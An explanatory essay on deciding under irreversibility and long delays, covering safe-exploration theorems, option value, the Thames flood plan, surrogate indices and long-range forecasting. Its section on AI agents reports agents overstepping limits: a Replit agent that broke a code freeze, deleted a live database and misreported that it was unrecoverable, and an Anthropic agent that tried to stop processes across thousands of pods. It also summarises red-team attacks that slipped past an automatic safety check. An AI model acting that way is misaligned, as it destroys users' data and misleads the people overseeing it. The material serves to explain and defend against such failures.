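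Even with a mentor and this assumption, the problem has no general solution. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the share of steps at which the agent asks the mentor shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle and zero at the edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help predict which is safe in the next.

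Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It can learn the right answer for at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of 0.0025%, but with about 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is one in 77,000.

The positive theorem excludes mentors whose behaviour is this patternless by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. Either the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have a finite VC dimension and the situations the agent faces must not concentrate too heavily in a few places. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the policies in the class can produce.

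The algorithm has two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random steps, and lowers the weight of policies that gave the wrong answer. It then picks a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights. This part limits the number of mistakes.
2. Before acting, it looks for an earlier situation in which it asked for help because things were unfamiliar and the mentor took the action it now proposes. If none is close enough to the present one, it asks again. This part limits the cost of each mistake.

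The total regret is then at most some constant times

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T.

Here d measures the complexity of the class of policies, σ measures how evenly spread the situations are, and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is negative, so the bound approaches zero as T grows.

### How slowly the guarantee improves

Describing a spot on an X-ray might take one dimension for its width, another for its density and two for its position. Each extra dimension slows the improvement. The table leaves out the logarithm and the other factors.

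| Dimensions | T^(−1/(2n+1)) after a million steps | Steps needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 8 times as many |
| 2 | 0.063 | 32 times as many |
| 5 | 0.285 | 2,048 times as many |
| 10 | 0.518 | 2.1 million times as many |
| 50 | 0.872 | 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many |

The logarithm loosens the bound further. After a million steps, log T is about 13.8. If the other factors equal 1, the bound is about 0.14 for one dimension and 0.87 for two. For five dimensions it is almost 4, which is uninformative because the regret is a difference between two probabilities and can't be more than 1.

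The bound improves so slowly because the agent has to ask for advice across the whole space of possible situations. If it needs advice at every tenth of the range along each dimension, it must ask roughly 10 questions for one dimension, 100 for two and ten billion for ten. Few real decisions can be described with only one or two numbers, so the theorem is more useful as a proof that safe learning is possible than as a guarantee that a particular system is safe.

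The 2025 paper goes further and asks for high reward as well as safety, in a world where some actions are irreversible and the agent is never reset. It builds the result in three steps:

1. It converts an algorithm that gets the right answer after every action into one that gets it only when it asks.
2. It adds the rule about asking for help in unfamiliar situations, which turns an algorithm that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe.
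3. It proves that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, measured as a sum over steps.

Ignoring a logarithm and constants, the final bound on regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and the bound on the number of questions has the same exponent. With n = 10 dimensions and a million steps, this is about 53% of T, so taken at face value, the agent could need help at more than half of all steps. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure perfectly how similar two situations are. An initial set of examples could improve the bounds considerably, since the agent in this model starts with no knowledge and learns only by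 asking.

Neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for a single choice, because each describes how a bound behaves as T grows, with constants that may be large, and a single choice has T = 1. At the first step, the algorithms sensibly have the agent ask the mentor, since it has no earlier advice to compare the situation with. The result is then only as good as the mentor's advice. A repair system can ask an inspector who has seen thousands of damp patches. A system that advises London on the Thames Barrier can ask engineers, but none of them has replaced the barrier before and seen how it turned out.

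### Learning when to do nothing

In a paper for the 2026 conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, Liaw and Plaut extended this line of research to an agent that has no mentor and can only act or abstain. If the agent abstains, its reward is always 0 and it doesn't learn what reward acting would have brought. If it acts, its reward is at most 1, but its loss has no limit. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and the reward from acting changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

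Two impossibility results apply to an agent that chooses in each round whether to act or abstain. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard bandit algorithms have this flaw because they start by trying every option once. If every situation is far from familiar, even a cautious agent can't achieve sublinear regret, because it can't safely find out whether acting is good. Its best choice is then to abstain every time.

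For cases in between, their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the situations into small groups and acts in each until the results show that acting there is harmful. The boundary's distance from the most familiar situation is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, which is about 4.6 for 100 rounds and 13.8 for a million. An agent with more rounds ahead can experiment with less familiar situations because any one loss is small compared with what it can still gain. For a single round the distance is zero, so the agent should act only if the situation falls in the same group as the most familiar one.

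Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is truly permanent, because a long enough time horizon T makes up for any given loss. But later successes can't make up for a patient's death. Their model also assumes that abstaining is harmless. This is plausible for a surgical robot that can stop before the first incision, but a city that keeps putting off work on its flood defences stays exposed to floods that the old ones can't stop.

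### Low-stakes settings

Another approach is to set permanent mistakes aside and study the problems that remain. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average performance matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. When circumstances change, the system may do badly at first, but retraining corrects it before it has done much harm.

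Christiano's formal goal is for a system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than

O(ρk√T).

T is the number of decisions. ρ (rho) is the largest difference that any one decision can make to expected utility, assuming that the system behaves as intended from then on. The delay k is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a system trained on it. So ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. The O means that the shortfall can be some constant times the expression in parentheses.

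T decisions can lose at most about ρT. If the constant is 1, the bound divided by this maximum is k/√T, so the bound is informative only when T is greater than k². If each day's rankings in a city's repair system count as one decision and k is seven days, the bound becomes informative after 49 days. It is about 37% of the maximum loss after one year and 12% after ten.

Suppose a school system chooses a curriculum every year and adult outcomes take thirty years to arrive. After a century, the bound is three times the maximum possible loss. It would become informative only after 900 years, and would take 90,000 years to fall to 10% of the maximum loss. The schools might do much better in practice, but the formula gives no reason to expect it. For the flood barrier, T is 1 and ρ is about as large as the whole value of the decision, so the bound is uninformative.

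Christiano assumes low stakes to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good objective to train on, and does not claim that the world is low-stakes. Even then, the bound has not been proved for neural networks. The standard training method satisfies a bound of this kind for simple "convex" training problems. Neural networks are not convex, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

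Decisions that are each low-stakes can still cause harm together. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if people couldn't understand the combined effect of the pieces.

Suppose a system divides a city's maintenance budget and the city retrains it every week on residents' ratings. Residents notice broken lifts but not silted drains, so each week the system moves 0.1% of the remaining drainage budget to something more visible. Each week's change is small and easy to reverse. The feedback is prompt, but it rewards the shift instead of correcting it. After ten years the drainage budget is down by about 40%, and the city may not discover the mistake until a storm floods its streets.

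## Acting now, waiting, or taking a reversible step

Some information arrives whether or not anyone acts. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall can wait ten years and have ten more years of tide records without risking anything on a trial, but it will have only the old wall to protect it in the meantime.

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why waiting can be valuable when an act is irreversible. Suppose a government can dam a valley or leave it wild. It can still build the dam later if it waits, but it can't get the valley back after building. A planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and then compares the totals treats both choices as equally final. That planner will build too readily, because the comparison omits the option value that comes from being able to respond to what the government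 learns later.

This argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Even a planner who cares only about expected value should count option value, because the expected value of waiting includes the value of being able to choose later. A city can therefore have good reason to delay an irreversible decision even if it rejects every cautious decision rule.

### A factory that can wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give a simple example in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm can spend $1,600 to build a factory that makes one unit of its product a year at no further cost and can't be used for anything else. The product sells for $200 now. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal chances, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%, so $1.10 next year is worth $1 today.

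If the firm builds now, it earns $200 at once and an average of $200 in every later year. At a 10% discount rate, those later earnings are worth $2,000 today, so the factory is worth $2,200. The firm gains $600 on average, which makes building now a good investment by the usual test.

Suppose the firm waits a year instead. If the price rises to $300, a factory built then is worth $300 + $3,000, or $3,300, and the firm gains $1,700. If the price falls to $100, the factory would be worth only $1,100, so the firm doesn't build. Waiting is therefore worth

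0.5 × 1,700 ÷ 1.1 = $773.

Waiting is better by $173. It costs the firm this year's $200 of sales but saves $145, because $1,600 paid next year is equivalent to $1,455 today. Avoiding a 50% chance of owning a factory that loses $455 in today's money is worth another $227.

The gain from waiting doesn't depend on the higher price. If that price were $400 instead of $300, building now and waiting would each be worth $500 more, and the gain from waiting would still be $173. Ben Bernanke, later the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle" in 1983. To decide whether to wait, the firm needs to know how likely it is to regret building and how much it would lose, but not how well things might go.

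Waiting is worthwhile only if the information arrives during the wait and could change the choice, and if the delay doesn't close off options. Changing the example shows what happens when one of these conditions fails, or when someone can undo the act.

| Change to the example | Building now | Waiting a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $773 | Wait |
| The firm must decide next year before it learns the new price | $600 | $545 | Build now |
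| The new price will be $220 or $180, so the firm would build either way | $600 | $545 | Build now |
| If the firm waits, there is a 30% chance that a rival takes the whole market | $600 | $541 | Build now |
| A buyer will take the factory back next year for the full $1,600 | $827 | $773 | Build now |

In the last case, the firm builds at once and sells if the price falls. Building now is better than waiting whenever the buyer offers more than $1,480, so even a partial refund can be enough. Making an act easier to undo can therefore do more good than postponing it. A refund of $1,000 would not help this firm, however, because the factory is worth $1,100 even at the low price.

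### When the delay is irreversible

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a small bat that lived only on one Australian island. Its numbers had been falling for years, and by 2006 scientists were recommending that the government breed some of the bats in captivity. That carried risks too, since nobody had bred the species before and every bat taken would weaken the wild population. The government approved a rescue in July 2009. The team went out in August, found a single bat and couldn't catch it, and nobody has recorded the species since. Tara Martin and colleagues told the story in *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (2012).

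More monitoring did bring information in those three years, but the government was losing the ability to use it. The government could have released captive bats at any time, but it could catch them only while some were left. A planner in 2006 should therefore have seen catching bats, rather than waiting, as the reversible choice.

In many decisions, both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. A power company that builds a wind farm now can't get its money back if the technology soon becomes much cheaper. If it waits and keeps burning coal, it can't easily take the carbon dioxide back out of the air. Option value then doesn't automatically favour either choice, so the company has to compare what it would lose by acting too early with what it would lose by acting too late.

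### Dividing the Thames decision into steps

A city can often do better than building everything now or doing nothing by taking the steps that are useful under any forecast, paying to keep the larger options open, and deciding in advance what would prompt the next step. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this into a planning method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013).

The planners first work out when each measure would stop meeting its objective, which they call its adaptation tipping point. A wall might be good enough until the sea has risen by 60 cm. They usually express the tipping point as a condition instead of a date, because the same rise could take sixty years or more than a hundred. They then draw a map, like a subway map, of the measures the city could switch to when each one reaches its tipping point. Finally, they choose what to monitor and which readings should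 trigger a change.

The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for construction. Suppose a new barrier takes thirty years from decision to opening, and the old one is reliable until the sea has risen by another 60 cm. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, it will rise 15 cm during construction, so the city must decide when the rise reaches 45 cm, ninety years from now. At 10 mm a year, it must decide at 30 cm, thirty years from now. The trigger therefore has to depend on the rate of rise as well as the level, because a city that still waited for 45 cm at the faster rate would start fifteen years too late.

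The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, is probably the best-known plan of this kind. It assumes the sea will rise about 90 cm by 2100, but the Environment Agency designed it so that the defences could cope with a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes and how much people build on the flood plain.

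| Step | When | How much it commits the city to |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain the walls and the present barrier, and secure land for a new one | Now | Little; the walls are needed anyway, and the agency could give up the land |
| Choose among the seven options for the barrier | By 2040 | A great deal, though the agency could still change course before building starts |
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier | By 2050 | A moderate amount; higher walls are useful with several of the options |
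| Have the chosen option working | By 2070 | Nearly everything, for several generations |

Securing land is the clearest example of buying an option. Suppose holding a site costs £20 million, there is a 20% chance the city will need it, and a worse site would then cost the city £300 million more. Holding the site saves £60 million on average, three times what it costs. But there is an 80% chance that the city won't need the site, in which case an auditor looking back may well call the spending a waste.

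The agency used the method in its ten-year review and the updated plan that followed in 2023. The original plan called for raising the upstream walls by 2065, and the update moved that date to 2050. Higher walls allow the agency to close the barrier less often than it did in the wet winter of 2013–14, when it closed it fifty times.

A fixed schedule drawn up in 2012 would have left the walls too low for fifteen years, which is evidence for reviewing the plan. It is not yet evidence that the plan will protect London, because a trigger is useful only if someone pays for the next step when it is due. The agency has changed a date, and dozens of councils and riverside landowners now have 27 years to do work they thought they had 42 years to do.

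Dividing up the decision doesn't make the barrier a repeated choice, either, because somebody will still have to commit to one design. But they will choose in 2040, with nearly thirty more years of tide records than the planners had in 2012, and with all seven options still available if the agency has kept the land. An AI system asked today to pick the best barrier should therefore also work out what London must do before 2040 so that it can still build any of the seven.

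### Instructions for AI agents

An AI agent that runs commands on someone's computer usually waits only a few minutes when it asks its user a question. Developers' instructions on irreversible actions follow the same reasoning as the Thames plan. The agent should do the harmless steps, find a reversible substitute for the harmful ones, and stop before any step where a mistake would be permanent.

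OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives instructions on all side effects, "especially irreversible ones". A model should prefer steps it can easily reverse itself to steps the user would have to reverse. Before it does something permanent, it may need to back up the current state, do a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing), and record what it has done and how to reverse it. When the user's goals are unclear, it should err on the side of caution and ask.

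In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help cleaning up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotions. In the good response, the assistant offers to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The list gives the user information while the choice can still change. Archiving resembles the factory with a refund, because it tidies the inbox at once and the user can still recover a message.

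OpenAI published a revised version of the document on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, one of which is minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new version also moves the principle on side effects from "root" level, which no user or developer can override, to "user" level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though its practical effect may be small, since users could already authorise an agent to do a great deal. Under a related root-level rule, a model must treat its side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Without that rule, an agent that wrongly guessed it was in a simulation might delete a real database.

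None of this gives a model an exact threshold. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model should balance these considerations against finishing the task quickly and effectively. OpenAI's published scores don't show how well its models do this. Guo and Wolfe (2026) reported in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec on 87% of test prompts, but the prompts covered only text conversations, not agents that use tools.

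Anthropic says in *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* that people should keep control of how agents pursue their goals, particularly before high-stakes decisions. It gives developers more specific advice in *Prompting best practices*, which warns that without guidance its model Claude Opus 4.6 might delete files, overwrite shared code or post to outside services. A sample prompt encourages the model to take local, reversible actions, such as editing a file or running a test, but to ask before taking actions that "are hard to reverse, affect shared systems, or could be destructive", such as deleting database tables, discarding uncommitted work or sending messages. The prompt also tells the model not to use a destructive action as a shortcut when it meets an obstacle.

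For payments, Anthropic recommends a stricter rule: the agent prepares a payment but never sends it, "even when a person says they have checked and approved it". The company adds that a written rule like this guides the model but doesn't enforce anything. A developer who wants to be sure an agent never pays should give it a tool that can queue a payment for a person to release, and no tool that can move money.

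### A deleted database

An incident in July 2025 shows why that distinction matters. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to restore it.

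The most obvious safeguard is to ask first, but the agent had been instructed to do that and didn't. A dry run on a copy would have revealed the empty tables, but the agent was working directly on the live data. Only the ability to roll back the database limited the damage, and that safeguard didn't depend on the agent's judgment. Even so, Lemkin might have given up on the rollback if he had believed the agent.

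Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss but not change anything. With separate databases, the same mistake would destroy only a copy. An agent could then keep experimenting to learn whether its code works, without Lemkin having to trust it with live data.

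A later agent nearly caused a much larger loss at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's model tried during a long session to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

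Individual incidents don't show how often such things happen. Anthropic had earlier classified 0.8% of a large sample of agents' actions as irreversible, but irreversible actions include sending an email the user asked for, which is usually harmless. Its 2026 figures are more relevant because they measure harm that users didn't explicitly request. They cover May and June sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the company's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the flagged sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Where an automatic check had replaced most approvals, the figure was 2.4%.

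Those shares cover only sessions that already looked suspicious, so they greatly overstate the risk in an ordinary session. People who choose automatic checks may also use the agent for different work. Even so, it is striking that sessions in which a person approved each step were no safer than those with automatic checks.

### When people stop reading the question

An agent that asks before every action lets its user refuse. But waiting for an answer is useful only if the agent learns something from it, and it learns nothing from a user who approves without reading. The agent has then delayed the action for no benefit, like the firm that waits a year and must still decide before it knows the price.

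Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts. Frequent prompts also defeat much of the purpose of an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that users can't start a large task and walk away if the agent needs permission for every file and command.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, by Anthropic's count. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the company tested directly whether people pay attention to the prompts. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty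 or more prompts.

The automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or just under 90%. The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default. But those two causes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

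The value of asking a user before acting depends on how attentive the user is. Suppose an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of doing £5,000 of permanent damage, an expected loss of £5, and answering a prompt takes 30p worth of the user's time. Asking is worthwhile if the user catches 17% of the bad cases, which saves 85p on average, but not if the user catches only 5%, which saves 25p. A backup that costs 5p and cuts the damage to £50 reduces the expected loss by £4.95, however attentive the user is.

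If the harmless questions are what wears down the user's attention, they have a drawback beyond the time they take. Some users stop the questions altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off its permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 2025, OpenAI warned of the same habit and advised against boundaries so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions.

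Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It lets safe actions through and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. Auto mode is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address.

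The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, designed attacks to get past the check, which missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Because the same check runs everywhere, its mistakes are correlated, and a command that gets past it once may get past it for every user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

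People also seem to pay more attention when the question is worth answering. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a single command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A person can judge a plan before the work begins, when it is still easy to change. An agent might therefore ask once about the plan, carry out the reversible steps without interrupting, and ask again just before the first irreversible one.

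## Estimating effects that lie decades ahead

A school system choosing a curriculum can't wait thirty years to see what its pupils earn as adults, so it has to estimate the effect from early results or forecasts.

### Predicting from early results

A single surrogate, such as a test score used in place of adult earnings, can miss much of a treatment's effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several surrogates into one prediction.

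The method needs two sets of records. One comes from an experiment too recent to show the later outcome. The other covers people whose early results and later outcomes are both known, whether or not they had the treatment.

1. In the older records, work out how the later outcome depends on the early results.
2. Use that relationship to predict the later outcome for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

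If S stands for the early results, X for a person's background and Y for the later outcome, the surrogate index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

the average later outcome among people with early results s and background x. Suppose a curriculum raises maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with £150 more in yearly earnings at age 35, and each extra point in reading with £100 more. The estimated effect is 4 × £150 + 2 × £100, or £800 a year.

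Even with random assignment, the method rests on two further assumptions. One is surrogacy, which means that once we know people's early results and background, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help us predict the later outcome. If the curriculum also makes pupils more confident, and confidence raises earnings without raising test scores, the £800 estimate is too low. It is too high if teachers merely drill pupils for the test.

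Comparability means that the same early results and background lead to the same later outcomes in both sets of records. A point in maths may be worth less in 2055 than it was to people who left school in 1995. A World Bank blog post gives the example of a job-training experiment in Guatemala whose analysts use employment records from Mexico.

Surrogacy can fail even if the curriculum affects earnings only through test scores. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, a hidden cause may affect both the early and the later results. If supportive parents raise both scores and earnings, and account for half the link between the two, the curriculum's real effect on earnings is £400 a year.

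### A job programme and two heart drugs

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, an experiment assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. The researchers had nine years of records, so they could set the later years aside, predict the result and compare it with what happened. They estimated the link between early and later employment from 13,725 people in three other places.

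Over the nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate for nine years (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded, so assuming that the gains of the first six quarters would last would have overestimated it by more than 80%. The index's prediction was within 0.3 points of the actual effect. Predicting the nine-year average was a little easier than it looks, because that average includes the six quarters the researchers had already observed. For the remaining seven and a half years, the figures imply a predicted effect of 5.0 points and an actual one of 5.3, which is still very close.

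Nobody at the time would have known that six quarters were enough, and an estimate made after three was a third too low. The comparability assumption also failed a direct test. Among people with the same background and first six quarters, those in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than those elsewhere. This had little effect on the estimate, probably because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when one group's outcomes are subtracted from the other's.

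The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers build a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how badly a plausible surrogate can fail. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs suppress the extra beats. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their extra beats. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (7.7%) over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). That is one extra death for about every 22 patients treated.

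The investigators stopped giving both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators still didn't know how the drugs had caused the extra deaths, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991).

Surrogacy had failed, because a treated patient was in more danger than an untreated one with the same heartbeat. Records on untreated patients could not have revealed this, however many there were. Early employment is a safer surrogate, since a job in the second year is already part of the nine-year outcome, whereas a steadier heartbeat matters only if it helps the patient live longer. Test scores are more like the heartbeat, because they matter mainly if they lead to better outcomes later.

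### A wider test

A school system can't judge how far to trust its £800 figure from one success and one disaster. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index on nine experiments in poorer countries, including cash grants, psychotherapy and treatment for intestinal worms. The outcomes came 5 to 20 years after treatment.

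The true effects averaged about 0.105 standard deviations, but estimates from the index were typically only about half that. The researchers suspect that the early surveys missed some of the ways the treatments helped. Comparability was not the main problem, because they had built the index from each experiment's own control group.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound, which seems too generous. For the method they examined most closely, the bias averaged −0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.089, so if it follows a bell curve, almost three in ten estimates would be too high. The standard errors were also only about half as large as those from the real long-term results. An AI system that reported only these standard errors as its uncertainty would be overconfident, because they don't include the chance that surrogacy fails.

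### What companies have learned

Online companies can check their surrogates more often than governments can, because a large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a one-day workshop.

Most of them thought changes rarely help at first and do harm later, or the reverse. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the outcome itself. But Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with weaker filters against low-quality posts such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and after two years they were less active.

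Early predictions can agree with later results most of the time and still lead to many wrong decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared a surrogate index's early predictions with two-month results in 200 Netflix experiments, and the two agreed about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the experiments had no significant effect at two months, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes the index favoured, 79% turned out to be worth making, and it missed 35% of the worthwhile ones.

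One warning from the workshop, that an action can raise a surrogate without improving the long-term outcome, matters especially for AI. Suppose people who use an app seven days after joining usually stay for months. A company that sends everyone a notification on day seven will raise use that day without giving anyone a reason to stay. A system that searches thousands of possible actions for the one with the best surrogate score is likely to find actions like this, even if the surrogate was reliable before the search began.

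*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (Qiu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, used at Uber. The system compares what customers do after late and punctual food deliveries that otherwise looked alike, then adds up the differences over the following period. This assumes that delays are effectively random among similar orders and that their effects fade. If the effect halves every month, six months of records capture about 98% of it. The published test used a simulator because Uber keeps its results confidential. The assumption that effects fade suits a late delivery better than a curriculum, whose main benefits may not begin until pupils start work.

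The workshop's experts agreed that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a company can do only a few. By "long" they usually meant months, and occasionally a year or two. If a school system started an experiment now to measure effects decades ahead, the results would only be ready for whoever chooses the curriculum in the 2050s.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Many decisions have no suitable early results, and the alternative is to ask people what they expect. It is hard to say how well this works over decades. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, an Open Philanthropy study of past forecasts, found that most were too vague to score and that few forecasters had given probabilities.

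A rare exception is a set of forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and scored in 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also forecast whether particular borders would change.

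The researchers used the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy fell with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons.

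Some forecasts over 25 years contain information, but this is weak evidence about experts in general. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The researchers deliberately chose to ask about things that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues also point out that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2022, the nuclear specialists would have lost their advantage.

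The forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. That is a serious limitation for a city planning its flood defences, because a 1% yearly risk would round to zero but adds up to 22% over 25 years. Checking a forecaster's answers for consistency catches some mistakes, such as a 25-year risk lower than the 10-year one, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

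### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. ForecastBench, the main comparison, scores AI systems against "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed every model on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, later projected that AI would catch up in November 2026. But in July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which more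 often require judgment about one-off events.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. *The copier line*, a critique of the scoring, says the human score on market questions is also based on only 57 resolved questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead of AI and would lose their lead in about six months.

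For decisions with distant effects, how far ahead forecasters have been tested matters more than which of them scores best. A system can join the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after its first forecasts, and 25 years is about 180 times as long. The superforecasters answered in 2024, so the comparison with them covers about two years at most, and the record of any system released in 2026 covers only months. Skill at forecasting next month's events may carry over to forecasting events in 2050, but nobody has tested whether it does.

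Researchers could get an earlier answer by training a model only on text written before 1997 and asking it Tetlock's questions. They would need to add many other questions, since a model could score well or badly by luck with only three new nuclear powers to predict.

### Scoring forecasts without the answer

Forecasters usually improve when they learn how accurate they were, and the prospect of a good score gives them a reason to try. For a question that resolves in 2055, neither the feedback nor the score will be available for decades. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed instead scoring forecasters on how well they predict the forecasts of another skilled group.

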